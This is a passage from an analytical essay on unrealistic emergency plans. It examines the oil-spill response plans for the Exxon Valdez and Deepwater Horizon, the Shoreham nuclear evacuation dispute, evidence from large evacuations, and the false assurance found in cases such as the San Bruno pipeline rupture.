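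The department's only strong sanction was to shut the pipeline by withholding approval, and its commissioner, Bill Ross, said he never considered doing so. Oil supplied more than 80 percent of Alaska's revenue. The three people who reviewed the 1987 plan all had other duties. According to *A Report to the President*, more than 8,700 shipments had crossed the sound without a serious incident, and companies and governments had let their readiness slip.

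Alyeska might not have stayed in charge even if it had been well equipped. Exxon had its own plan to manage any major spill from one of its ships, and it took over on the second day. Skinner and Reilly found that neither company's plan referred to the other's or established who would command. They wrote that the plans for the sound had "an unreal quality" without realistic worst cases and enough equipment.

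### BP's plan and the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion and fire struck the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the seabed, 5,000 feet below the surface, until engineers closed a cap over the well on 15 July.

BP had planned for a much faster flow of oil than actually occurred. According to the Coast Guard's review of the response, *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report* (2011), the company's regional plan had a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day from another well. For Macondo itself, BP estimated a worst case of 162,000. Government scientists later concluded that the well released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the end. BP had contracts with two spill-response organizations, and it put the capacity of their skimmers at almost 492,000 barrels a day, nearly eight times the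 well's initial flow.

The government estimated that the Deepwater Horizon spill released 4.9 million barrels of oil, give or take 10 percent, which BP disputed as too high. Skimmers collected about 3 percent of the oil, crews burned 5 percent, and dispersants broke up 8 percent. Devices at the well captured 17 percent before it entered the sea, the most of any response method. If the government's estimate is right, skimmers recovered roughly 148,000 barrels in 87 days, an average of 1,700 a day.

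| | Promised or assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Exxon Valdez, 1989** | | |
| Size of spill | 8.4 million gallons | about 10.8 million gallons |
| Arrival of equipment barge | within 5 hours | 14 hours 24 minutes |
| Oil recovered | about 50% at sea | about 1.5% in the first three days, including oil dispersed or burned |
| **Deepwater Horizon, 2010** | | |
| Flow per day | 250,000 barrels (162,000 for this well) | 62,000 barrels, falling to 53,000 |
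| Skimming per day | capacity of almost 492,000 barrels | about 1,700 barrels on average |
| Share skimmed | no single figure, but capacity exceeded the worst case | 3% |
| Share burned | an additional method, with no share given | 5% |
| Share captured at the well | regulations required no plan for it | 17% |

Journalists soon found absurd errors in BP's plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the 582-page document named walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none live near it. The plan also listed Peter Lutz as a wildlife expert four years after his death and gave wrong telephone numbers for several other experts. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from an association of public employees who work on the environment, quotes the entry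 that lists the walruses.

All four animals live in Alaska, which suggests somebody reused text from a plan for northern waters. Reuse would have been easy, since BP didn't write the document. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) bears the copyright of a consulting firm, The Response Group. At a House hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey said that the Gulf plans of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell were virtually identical to BP's, and that three of them also mentioned walruses.

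BP's plan did not explain how the company would deal with a blowout in deep water. PEER noticed this omission too, and it was more serious than the inclusion of walruses. The walruses got the most attention, but that error showed only that nobody had read the plan carefully, and correcting it would not have helped recover any oil. Regulations did not require BP to plan for capturing oil at the seabed. According to *Stopping the Spill*, by staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, neither industry nor government was ready for a deepwater blowout, and BP had to build new containment devices while the oil was flowing.

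The federal regulator approved the plan after checking that it had all the required parts and looking more closely at some of them, including the worst case. BP gave no data or method for its worst-case figure of 250,000 barrels, but the regulator accepted it. The Coast Guard, which directs the response to a spill at sea, was entitled to comment on the plan and did not. Many of its staff with prominent posts in the response told the Coast Guard's reviewers that they had never seen the plan. The reviewers still concluded that BP had complied with the regulations and that its arrangements should have been adequate to contain the oil. This is worse than a finding that BP had broken the rules, because it means that a company could follow all of them and still be unable to do what it promised.

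While the well was still flowing, Clarke defined a successful response as one that recovers 20 percent of the oil. He wrote that nobody had ever managed this on open water and predicted that BP wouldn't either. He was right, since skimming recovered only 3 percent. Another 17 percent was captured at the well, but it doesn't count towards his threshold because it never reached open water. He also thought it highly likely that the companies had assumed that what worked in shallow water would work in deep water, though he admitted he had no definite evidence yet. A blowout in the Gulf in 1979 had lasted almost ten months, so in his view the industry had no excuse for failing to imagine another.

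In an interview with the environmental magazine Grist that May, Clarke recalled giving a talk about fantasy documents at a conference full of regulators and oil-industry people, who disliked the talk. Afterwards, a man quietly told him that he was probably right, but that "we kind of have to pretend" something can be done. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed man, but it suggests that at least some insiders had noticed the problem and could not easily say so in public.

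### Why more skimmers would not have been enough

A skimmer can collect only the oil that it meets. The amount depends on the width of water it sweeps, its speed, and the thickness of the oil:

oil met per second = width × speed × thickness

Crews can do little about the first two. Long booms can funnel oil towards a skimmer, but oil escapes underneath if the boat tows them much faster than about one knot. Thickness is the main difficulty because oil spreads very quickly. By noon on the first day in Alaska, the slick measured three miles by five and, if spread evenly, would have been about a millimetre thick. Two days later it covered more than 50 square miles, averaging a third of a millimetre or less. It eventually scattered over 3,000 square miles, an average of about five thousandths of a millimetre.

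A boat sweeping a path 30 metres wide at half a metre per second (about one knot) for twelve hours a day would encounter about 4,000 barrels of oil a day in a slick one millimetre thick. It would encounter about 1,200 barrels a day in the slick as it was two days later, and about 20 in the final slick. Clearing the whole spill in a day would have taken about 60 boats on the first day, 200 on the third and 12,000 by the end. These figures are rough. Real slicks are uneven, so crews can look for thick patches, but they also lose time searching and unloading, and they collect a lot of water with the oil.

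More equipment nearby would have helped in Alaska. The 80,000 feet of boom and six boats that the state wanted in the sound might have multiplied what crews recovered in the calm first days. But to recover half the spill, Alyeska would have needed dozens of crewed boats with empty tanks at a remote reef within hours. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, which the state set up after the accident, put prevention first because cleanup methods were still "primitive and inadequate".

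Other methods could not easily make up the difference, partly because they need different weather. Skimming and burning work best on a calm sea, but dispersants need waves to mix them into the oil. A test of dispersants on the first day in Alaska failed because the water was too still. By Sunday there were enough waves and the tests went well, but after that night's storm no method could treat most of the slick.

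The Deepwater Horizon spill is better evidence that a shortage of equipment was not the only problem, because BP and the government brought in skimmers from across the country and abroad. Fresh oil also surfaced every day, so crews did not have to chase a single ageing slick. The flow still far exceeded what they could handle, partly because a five-mile safety zone around the crowded well site kept skimmers away from some of the thickest oil.

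BP's figure of 492,000 barrels a day came from an official measure called effective daily recovery capacity. Under the federal rules, planners counted 20 percent of what a skimmer's pump could move in 24 hours, to allow for darkness, waves and thickened oil. BP's contractors must have had pumps rated at nearly 2.5 million barrels a day in total. But a pump's rating indicates only how fast it can move oil that has already reached it. The calculation did not include the thickness of the slick, so a skimmer had the same official capacity in a deep pool of oil as in a film thinner than a hair. The *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report* called the measure "highly inaccurate and unreliable".

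### Whether the reforms worked

Defenders of oil-spill planning can fairly reply that the Alyeska plan predates the reforms. Soon after the spill, Alaska ordered Alyeska to build a response system for a 10-million-gallon spill within 38 days or have the terminal shut. The order required two escort vessels for every loaded tanker, at least twelve response workers on duty around the clock, a start to containment within two hours, and the capacity to skim 10,000 barrels a day. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required companies to plan for a worst case and new tankers to have double hulls.

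The reply is largely right about Prince William Sound. Loading the barge is what went wrong in 1989, and a crew on duty all night can do it. The skimming target is far above what Alyeska managed then, though far below what its old plan promised. If crews had skimmed 10,000 barrels a day from the first hour through the three calm days, they would have recovered about 30,000 barrels, or an eighth of the spill. The new system was much better, but it could not have recovered the 50 percent in the old scenario.

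The tug escorts and double hulls, which prevent or reduce spills, probably do more good than the response measures. A tug can hold a drifting tanker off the rocks, and the Coast Guard estimated that a double hull could have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60 percent. No skimming fleet has come close to that reduction. The sound's later safety record is weaker evidence for these measures than it appears. No spill on that scale happened there in the thirty years after 1989, but if Alyeska was right to expect one every 241 years, the chance of thirty years without one was 88 percent even without reforms.

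The reply fails for the Gulf. BP wrote its plan under the Oil Pollution Act, and the misleading measure of skimming capacity was a reform. Caplis explains in *How Much is Enough?*, a paper from the federal bureau that now oversees offshore safety, that agencies adopted the measure after the Exxon Valdez so that they could match equipment to a worst-case spill. Officials could check the number, and companies could meet it by signing contracts for more pumps. In the 1980s, Alyeska's reviewers at least argued about whether its recovery rates were real. By 2009 the official formula had replaced that argument, and its results were wrong.

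To address these faults, the Coast Guard's reviewers recommended that companies submit enough data for others to verify the worst-case flow, plan for relief wells, and keep standing contracts for equipment that can capture oil at the source. They also called for a review of the capacity measure. Caplis presents newer tools for estimating what response equipment can do. Several oil companies set up a joint firm to keep well-capping equipment ready for the Gulf.

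The capping equipment is the most promising of these changes. A cap stopped the flow at Macondo, and engineers can practice lowering one to the seabed. It is also designed to stop oil at the well, before it spreads across the sea. One success does not show that a cap would fit every damaged well or hold against higher pressure, but companies can test for both in advance.

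## Plans to evacuate around nuclear plants, and the evidence that evacuations often work

People have driven away from storms, floods, fires and chemical leaks thousands of times, so plans to evacuate the area around a nuclear plant have much more past success to draw on than oil companies' plans for huge spills at sea, which had none. Clarke still counted these evacuation plans among his fantasy documents. In the dispute over the plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, both sides had to produce evidence about how people behave in an evacuation.

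### How a plan became a condition for a licence

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had required a plan only for people within two miles of the plant, while Pennsylvania required one for five miles. Senior NRC staff relied on fragmentary and partly mistaken information when they advised the state to evacuate.

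The federal appeals court in *County of Rockland v. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* wrote that the accident had shown that improvised responses were ineffective. In 1980, partly on the advice of a presidential commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered state and local governments within ten miles of a reactor to write emergency plans. Before a new plant could run at full power, the NRC also had to find reasonable assurance that protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency, according to an NRC staff paper. Because of the word "will", the case for a licence depended partly on how drivers, police officers and parents would behave.

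### A plan without the county

Shoreham is on the north shore of Long Island, about 60 miles east of New York City. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the plant and worked with Suffolk County on emergency planning for about ten years. In February 1983, the county legislature concluded that no plan could protect residents and stopped taking part. The main roads off the island run west towards the city, so many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to evacuate. Clarke made a similar point about Long Island, which Guillén summarized as saying that moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if everyone cooperates.

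An appeals court ruled that the county's refusal did not violate federal law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987). The GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* (1986) explains that state and local governments usually wrote the plan for the area outside a plant, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency reviewed it. Because the county refused, LILCO wrote the plan for Shoreham itself and proposed to carry it out with its own employees, who would sound the sirens, broadcast warnings and direct traffic until the police arrived.

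The plan's opponents filed almost a hundred objections, some arguing that the law barred a private company from doing these things. In 1985 the NRC's licensing board, the panel of judges hearing the case, refused to approve the plan. The board had seen no sign that the state or county would ever take part, and it would not speculate about what they might do in an accident.

LILCO replied with what lawyers called the realism argument, that officials would help in a real accident, whatever they had said beforehand. The NRC later turned this argument into a regulation. Chief Judge Campbell's court upheld the regulation, according to ELR's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). He explained that it let the NRC presume that state and local officials would do their best to protect the public and would generally follow the utility's plan.

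It is reasonable to presume that officials would have tried to help. County police would hardly have stood by during a reactor accident because their employer had once opposed the plant. It is much less safe to presume that they would have followed LILCO's plan, because they had never rehearsed it and would have had to learn it during the accident. Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, told the White House counsel that federal officials were to "stand in" for the missing local ones in the 1986 exercise. Suffolk County responded by making it a misdemeanour to play the part of its officials.

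"Prosaic Organizational Failure" (Clarke and Perrow, 1996) uses Shoreham as its main case and treats LILCO's plan as a fantasy document. The failures in the title are ordinary ones, such as late messages and badly trained staff. Perrow was not neutral, since the *Charles Perrow CV* lists work in 1986 as a consultant and witness for the county against the plant. The licensing board had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988). The judges decided all the remaining issues in LILCO's favour, after they and their predecessors had heard over 200 witnesses on several hundred days.

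The board resolved the realism dispute against the state and county not on the evidence but as a penalty for refusing to comply with orders to disclose information. The penalty may have been fair to LILCO, but it could not establish what the county's police would do in an accident.

### Whether only the people told to leave would leave

To estimate how many cars would be on the road during an evacuation, LILCO's planners, like others, started from the number of people inside the zone that officials would order to evacuate. The Three Mile Island accident gave their critics reason to doubt that starting point. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, roughly 3,400 people. A later telephone survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within fifteen miles left, or about 42 for every person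 the governor had advised to go.

That ratio slightly overstates how far off the planners were, because small children have to travel with someone. But even if each of the 3,400 had taken three relatives along, only 13,600 people would have left, less than a tenth of the actual number. Most of the rest were part of what researchers call a shadow evacuation, in which people leave although officials have not told them to.

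These extra cars matter because a road can carry only so many an hour:

hours to clear = number of cars ÷ cars the roads can carry per hour

Suppose the roads out of a zone carry 3,000 cars an hour. If 20,000 cars leave, the last one gets out in under seven hours. If another 40,000 cars from outside the zone take the same roads, clearing all of them takes twenty hours, and some of the people nearest the reactor may be at the back of the queue.

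The geographers Donald Zeigler and James Johnson predicted this kind of problem for Long Island. They relied mainly on a 1982 telephone survey that asked residents what they would do in an accident at Shoreham, and concluded that the ten-mile planning zone was too small. Sandia National Laboratories' *Identification and Analysis of Factors Affecting Emergency Evacuations*, which the NRC later commissioned, summarizes the replies. John Sorensen argued in 1986 that people decide whether to leave by weighing the risk to themselves and their alternatives, rather than out of a special dread of radiation. Michael Lindell and a co-author blamed the scale of the exodus at Three Mile Island partly on confusing and conflicting information, and recommended telling people accurately what was happening and what else they could do. Mileti and Peek (2000) likewise found that people's response to a warning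 depends on its content and how it reaches them.

If this is right, a good plan could reduce a shadow evacuation by giving people better information. The plan would then depend on officials having that information and passing it on, and at Three Mile Island they did neither well. Clarke, who thinks that panic in disasters is largely a myth, cited the accident as an example of decision makers withholding information because they feared causing panic. The utility's representatives had failed to tell even government officials how serious the situation was.

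LILCO also had trouble finding a station to broadcast its warnings. A local radio station, WALK, withdrew from the plan, so LILCO turned to WPLR in Connecticut, whose participation soon became doubtful too. LILCO then relied on the state's emergency network, which a New York City station, WCBS, would activate. The signal was the only part of this arrangement that LILCO could measure. Its engineers found that the WCBS signal around Shoreham was 580 microvolts per metre, well above the 30 that the warning radios in people's homes needed. The county objected that WCBS had never agreed to take part, but the judges accepted the arrangement without a hearing.

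### Whether the bus drivers would come

In a reactor accident, a school bus driver with children of her own might have to choose between collecting other people's children and fetching hers. Sociologists call this role conflict. LILCO's plan relied on regular school bus drivers, who did not work for the company, so LILCO could not have evacuated the schools if many drivers had gone home first.

In 1982, Stephen Cole, a sociologist working for Suffolk County, asked drivers what they would do. Of those who answered, 69 percent said they would first make sure their families were safely out of the zone, and only 24 percent said they would report for work. In a separate survey, 55 percent of volunteer firefighters said they would try to report quickly. When Cole surveyed firefighters again in 1988, he concluded that the county could count on fewer than a third of them. He attributed the drop to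 a better questionnaire and to the Chernobyl accident, which had happened between the two surveys.

LILCO's experts answered with evidence of what people had done in past emergencies. Russell Dynes had reviewed more than 6,000 Disaster Research Center interviews and found no case in which absent staff had undermined an emergency organization. He testified that having too many helpers was the more likely problem. Robert Kelly's team telephoned drivers from 19 evacuations. None had refused to drive, and at most a tenth of any group had arrived late because they had helped their families first.

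The county pointed out that the interviews were not specifically about role conflict, that the people interviewed may have wanted to look good, and that none of the emergencies involved radiation. Kelly had also rechecked only the answers that suggested a driver had abandoned the job, which could make abandonment look rarer than it was but not more common. The county's witnesses also cited Lewis Killian, who studied four disasters and reported in 1952 that most people torn between duties chose their families or, in some cases, friends.

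The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. A firefighter can put family first and still turn up, for example by driving home, finding the children safe and getting to the station an hour later. The county's witnesses could not name an emergency response that had failed because of role conflict. The judges gave more weight to "what people have in fact done" than to what people predicted they would do. Dennis Mileti, a sociologist who testified for LILCO, had found a similar gap in research on earthquakes. After something close to an earthquake prediction, people behaved quite differently from how they had told interviewers they would.

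The judges were probably right about the polls. Many people on Long Island hated the plant and could say so to a pollster without consequence. LILCO's witnesses also cited a study of fifty large evacuations in which they knew of no abandoned posts, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Even if a reactor accident were like those fifty events, zero failures in fifty would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. A reactor accident might also be different. The same witnesses conceded that drivers might stay away if they thought a radioactive plume directly threatened their families, and a driver who lived inside the ten-mile zone might well have thought so.

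LILCO calculated that a single trip to every school would take 509 drivers, and proposed to train 613 of its own employees. They would include a substitute for each of the 301 regular drivers and 312 people for the remaining 208 buses. Some would be alerted by pager and would telephone the others, and all would go straight to the bus yards, where packets with their assignments would be waiting. The judges thought the substitutes unnecessary but welcomed them, since the plan now "swamps any possible shortfall of bus drivers".

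The judges wrote in the same decision that nobody had shown there would be enough buses for the Shoreham plan, and that the new plan needed far more of them than the old one. They left the NRC's staff to count the buses. The buses are a better reason than the drivers to suspect that the plan was a fantasy, because a utility can train its employees to drive but needs another organization's vehicles.

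The judges dismissed the county's polls about shadow evacuation for the same reason as its polls about bus drivers, because they held that past behaviour outweighs opinion polls. But at Three Mile Island, more than a hundred thousand people had left without being told to. The judges did not draw the conclusion, but by their own principle this should have counted in the county's favour.

### What happened in large evacuations

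Nuclear planners relied on evidence from storms and floods because they had almost nothing else to use. Zeigler and colleagues, in an article on Three Mile Island, cite a list of more than 500 disasters, such as hurricanes, floods and train derailments, that required evacuation from 1960 to 1973. The list's compilers calculated that these disasters forced almost 90,000 people a year from their homes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of protective action risks* drew on 310 completed surveys about evacuations and found very few reports of panic or traffic jams. Jams were more likely when people came home than when they left.

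Clarke would call the resemblance between other emergencies and a reactor accident an apparent affinity, but the planners could reply that it is real. For a driver, leaving because of chlorine gas is much like leaving because of radiation, and either way most people need a warning, a car and an open road. The nuclear case may be easier in some respects. Milligan, an emergency specialist, told Scientific American that a nuclear accident tends to affect a much smaller area than a major hurricane. But forecasters can usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, which gives hospitals and bus companies time to prepare.

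For a long time, the NRC lacked good evidence that evacuations work. After the attacks of September 11, its staff reviewed emergency planning around reactors and tried to verify that they do. They found no systematic government study, only what the acknowledgments of the resulting report describe as "anecdotal assumptions of effectiveness". By then the NRC had been licensing plants for two decades based partly on evacuation plans.

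In a study published in 2005, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories searched for every evacuation of at least 1,000 people on the US mainland between January 1990 and June 2003, and found 230. They ranked these by how hard a test each had been, favouring events that were large and recent, had technological or malicious causes, or took place near a reactor or in an area prone to hurricanes. From the top 100 they chose 50 for detailed study, 33 of which had technological causes. They used interviews and published reports to fill in a questionnaire on each evacuation, then scored the evacuation by how many of seven areas, such as communications, traffic and law enforcement, had problems.

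The results support the planners. The researchers judged that all 50 evacuations had saved lives. Sixteen had no trouble in any of the seven areas, and another 21 had trouble in only one. More than half took less than three hours. People died while fleeing in only one evacuation, during a 1991 wildfire in the hills near Berkeley, California. Shadow evacuations occurred in 18 cases but impeded traffic in only five.

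The five cases in which the extra cars did harm were all in Florida. Four were hurricane evacuations, two of which moved over 600,000 people each. Florida is a peninsula, so people can leave in only a few directions, as on Long Island. A small leak from Shoreham might have resembled the 13 cases in which the extra cars did no harm, but an accident that frightened much of the island into leaving would have been closer to the Florida cases.

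The study has other limits. None of its 230 evacuations involved radiation. The researchers included only events in which at least 1,000 people left, so a town that should have evacuated but didn't would be left out. They also warned that 50 cases are few for statistical analysis and that some of the associations they found could be noise.

The researchers also concluded that large evacuations work "whether preplanned or ad hoc". In about a quarter of the cases, officials improvised the chain of command, and only one of the 50 communities had a plan that estimated how long evacuation would take. At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred thousand people left without anything like LILCO's plan. These findings are evidence against the view that evacuating a large area is close to impossible. But they also mean that a successful evacuation is weak evidence for the plan behind it, because people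 might have got out just as well without one.

Planning probably helps a little. Officials told the researchers that training, exercises and cooperation between agencies had made a difference. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission study covered 11 large evacuations that affected the planning zones of 14 nuclear plants, none of them caused by a reactor. Emergency staff confirmed that many of these responses had benefited from arrangements made for a nuclear accident.

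### The patients at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within about a day, the authorities extended the evacuation zone in steps from two kilometres to twenty, an area where nearly 80,000 people lived. The earthquake had damaged roads and telephone lines, yet almost everyone who could travel got out, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. For most people, the evacuation went much as research on evacuations from storms and chemical leaks would have predicted.

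According to Callen and McKenna, about 50 hospital patients died during or shortly after an evacuation that lacked the medical support they needed. Death rates among the elderly also rose because of long displacement, and because people could not stay long in areas where the authorities had advised them to shelter.

These deaths do not clearly support either side's argument. The dispute at Shoreham was largely about whether helpers would turn up and whether the roads would clear. But a frail patient can die even if the bus comes promptly and meets no traffic, because she also needs a nurse, oxygen, warmth and a bed at the destination. Sandia's researchers had seen signs of this problem. Eighteen of their 50 cases involved moving people from places such as hospitals, nursing homes, prisons and schools, and in some there were too few trained people to drive the buses and ambulances. In at least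 one case, officials kept hospital patients indoors and set the ventilation to recirculate the air, because moving them outside seemed more dangerous.

At Shoreham, the NRC's commissioners ruled in 1987 that the plan had to include time estimates for evacuating hospitals. LILCO then produced them, and the judges approved. Such estimates are useful, but they do not show whether patients would survive the journey or be safer staying put. A successful evacuation of the zone could still do these patients more harm than the radiation would.

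### When parts of a plan work

Some parts of the Shoreham plan were sound and others doubtful, so the term "fantasy" is more useful for describing a particular promise than the whole document. LILCO had good grounds for promising that enough drivers would come, weaker grounds for promising enough buses, and very little evidence that a hostile county government would carry out the plan.

The harm from one bad promise depends on how much of the plan relies on it. A school evacuation needs both drivers and buses, so 613 trained drivers could not make up for missing vehicles. A family with a car could still get away even if the school plan collapsed. In the oil-spill plans, by contrast, nearly everything depended on skimming. When part of an evacuation plan fails, most people may still escape, but the failure harms those who cannot leave without help.

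LILCO's plan would probably have been good enough for a slow leak that threatened a few miles around Shoreham, with or without the county's help. Past evacuations give much less reason to think it would have worked for a fast release that sent much of Long Island onto the roads, and in that case Clarke and Perrow's doubts seem justified.

Nobody will find out whether LILCO's evacuation plan would have worked, because the plant never ran commercially. In 1989 LILCO agreed to sell it to a state agency for a dollar, and six weeks later the NRC issued the full-power licence anyway, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow*. The company had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the plant. The plan had satisfied the regulator, but the plant never opened largely because local people and officials doubted that they could get away from it in an accident.

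## Whether unrealistic plans do harm or some good

LILCO's evacuation plan neither saved nor endangered anyone, because Shoreham never ran commercially. Clarke believed that plans like it usually make things worse, and he writes on his website that society would be "safer, smarter, and fairer" if organizations admitted that they cannot control the uncontrollable.

The argument that unrealistic plans do harm has three premises. An unrealistic plan lets people go ahead with something dangerous. Those who believe in the plan then become less watchful and spend less on prevention. The plan also keeps them from learning how little they could do in a disaster. If all three are true, admitting how little can be done would be safer than having the plan.

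Guillén noticed that Clarke wavered on whether unrealistic plans do harm. In some parts of the book, Clarke describes organizations that write their plans and carry on as before, so the plans are useless but harmless. Towards the end, Clarke says such plans make organizations less vigilant. Guillén suspected that the plans add to the danger, but wanted a clearer and better supported answer to this "cardinal question".

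Both views could be right about different people. The crew at an oil terminal may never open the plan, while the official who licenses the terminal relies on it. The plan then doesn't change how the crew works, but it still adds to the danger if the official would otherwise have demanded more boats.

### Permission to go ahead

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that "enabling devices", such as a safety plan written so that work can start, can reduce safety in four ways. They can become more speculative than functional. They can make assumptions look more real by putting them in writing. They can let people feel they have dealt with a problem they haven't solved. Eventually, they can lead managers to manage the document instead of the danger. For example, a building site manager might check every morning that someone has signed the form about supporting the walls of a trench, but never look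 at the trench. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Licensing law provides firmer evidence that emergency plans have practical effects. Where regulators require an acceptable plan before a reactor can run at full power, as they did at Shoreham, the plan determines whether the plant runs.

The plan's effect in Alaska is less clear because the state depended on oil revenue. If officials had already decided to let the oil flow, the plan was only paperwork for that decision. They might still have used the lack of a credible plan to bargain for more equipment, as the state did after the spill.

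The benefits of a dangerous activity may justify the activity, but they don't justify an unrealistic plan. Nuclear plants produce electricity, and tankers carry fuel that people need, so a defender of the plans could also argue that these activities are worth the danger. But people cannot judge whether a danger is worth accepting if the plan understates it.

### False assurance

A document or procedure creates false assurance when it makes people confident in safety without evidence that could have shown danger. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead battery is silent whether or not the kitchen is on fire, so its owner learns nothing from the silence, but she may sleep soundly because of it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" and argue that it occurs in everyday safety work as well as before accidents.

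The argument that fantasy documents do harm draws on historical instances, which can show that false assurance exists but not how much danger it adds. If nine in ten companies that had a disaster relied on hollow paperwork, but so did nine in ten companies that didn't have one, the paperwork may have made no difference. Safety researchers seldom make such comparisons. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, although regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on them. They also called accidents "the most interesting and least useful objects of investigation", because each one fits too many explanations. Clarke's critics also lack good evidence that the paperwork helps.

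The most detailed case of false assurance outside Clarke's own work is a gas pipeline that ruptured under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, in September 2010. A bad weld made in 1956 caused the rupture, which killed eight people and started a fire that destroyed 38 homes. In *Integrity Management and Fantasy Planning*, Hayes (2014) used investigation reports and transcripts of evidence to study the engineers responsible for the pipe. They had "elaborate algorithms and graphs" that supposedly showed the risk declining, but the analysis had little connection with the real danger. Meanwhile, the company fitted its expensive inspections to the available budget.

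Hayes and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins developed this argument in *Nightmare Pipeline Failures*, a book about two American pipeline disasters. They judged that some of the companies' plans were "wildly optimistic" and served as statements that the hazard was under control "rather than as real instruments of control" (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *New book on pipeline safety has OHS lessons for all*, 2015).

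Cost-cutting could explain much of this even if no one was falsely reassured. Hayes and Hopkins point out that the pipeline's owner, PG&E, was a regulated utility and could not raise its profits by charging customers more, so it cut maintenance costs. An executive determined to cut inspections may do so whatever the graphs show. Reassuring graphs probably make the cuts easier to defend, but we cannot tell from Hayes's documents how many inspections PG&E would have paid for without the graphs.

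San Bruno also differs from Clarke's cases because the disaster was preventable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American pipeline accidents, blamed a poor inspection programme for missing the defective pipe. It also found that regulators had exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed the fault. This makes San Bruno more like the Nimrod crash than like mail delivery after a nuclear war. Hayes and Hopkins reject the idea that major accidents are inevitable and call Perrow's theory of normal accidents "vacuous". They recommend inspecting the pipe properly rather than admitting that nobody can control it.

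A later NTSB study of such inspection programmes found that the federal requirements had kept failures from corrosion and bad welds low, but found no evidence of an overall improvement. A single programme can evidently include both real inspections and symbolic graphs.

The people closest to a plan may be the least likely to be falsely reassured by it, as the warning from Alyeska's marine superintendent suggests. False reassurance is more likely among people who see only the finished document, such as legislators, neighbours and senior managers. They don't carry out inspections, but they influence inspection budgets.

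### Whether plans get in the way of learning

Clarke and Perrow argued that organizations use plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others, and that this helps explain why high-risk industries learn so poorly. Hayes found an example at San Bruno, where the company repaired small failures and then forgot about them. Each failure was evidence of the condition of the pipes, but managers who believed the risk was falling had little reason to look for it. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) describes suppressed feedback in the British programme to buy the Ajax armoured vehicle.

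Exercises should help, because they let people fail safely, but *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that British exercises had become rituals. In one series, Project Argus, people who ran places such as shops and hotels watched a film of a bomb exploding, then worked through a timetable of what to do in the first five minutes, the first fifteen, and so on. According to the essay, the exercises left out the causes of the attack and led participants to a conclusion the organizers had chosen in advance.

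The essay relies on notes from a few sessions and on official manuals, and one of its own examples suggests that exercises can be useful. In a rehearsal of an aircraft evacuation, many passengers stayed in their seats for some time, waiting for two crew members to lead them, because they hadn't realized the two were playing dead. The essay presents this as evidence that exercises make people passive, but an airline could use it to improve its safety briefing.

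### What people gain from planning

Emergency planners often defend an imperfect plan by pointing to the work that went into it. *The Nature of Planning*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, distinguishes planning, the process of preparation, from the plan that results. By the time a town has finished its flood plan, the police have the fire chief's mobile number, the council has bought camp beds, and a lawyer has worked out who may close a road. All of this would help after a chemical leak, even if the plan doesn't mention one.

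London's fire brigade, quoted in *The myth of preparedness*, says that exercises based on extreme events also prepare the emergency services for similar but smaller events, which are more likely. The evacuations that benefited from arrangements for a nuclear accident support this view.

How much of a plan carries over to a different disaster depends on what the planners had in mind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that government capabilities designed for one scenario rarely work well in others. Protective suits for a chemical attack, for example, are not much use in a flood. They note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities derived from them. They propose looking for capabilities that would help in many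 scenarios instead of preparing for the one that seems most likely.

### The UK's plan for the wrong pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested both sides of the argument, but not the premise that plans let dangerous activities go ahead, because a pandemic is not an activity that needs approval. The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was for influenza. In 2019, people at home and abroad widely believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the official inquiry, concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. The government "virtually abandoned" the strategy the first time it was needed in a pandemic. By June 2023, more than 225,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19.

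It made sense to worry about influenza, which had caused several pandemics since 1918, including one that killed about 50 million people. But there was reason to worry about coronaviruses too. SARS killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and a related virus, MERS, spread through South Korean hospitals in 2015. Hallett accepted that influenza deserved priority, but not to the "effective exclusion" of other diseases.

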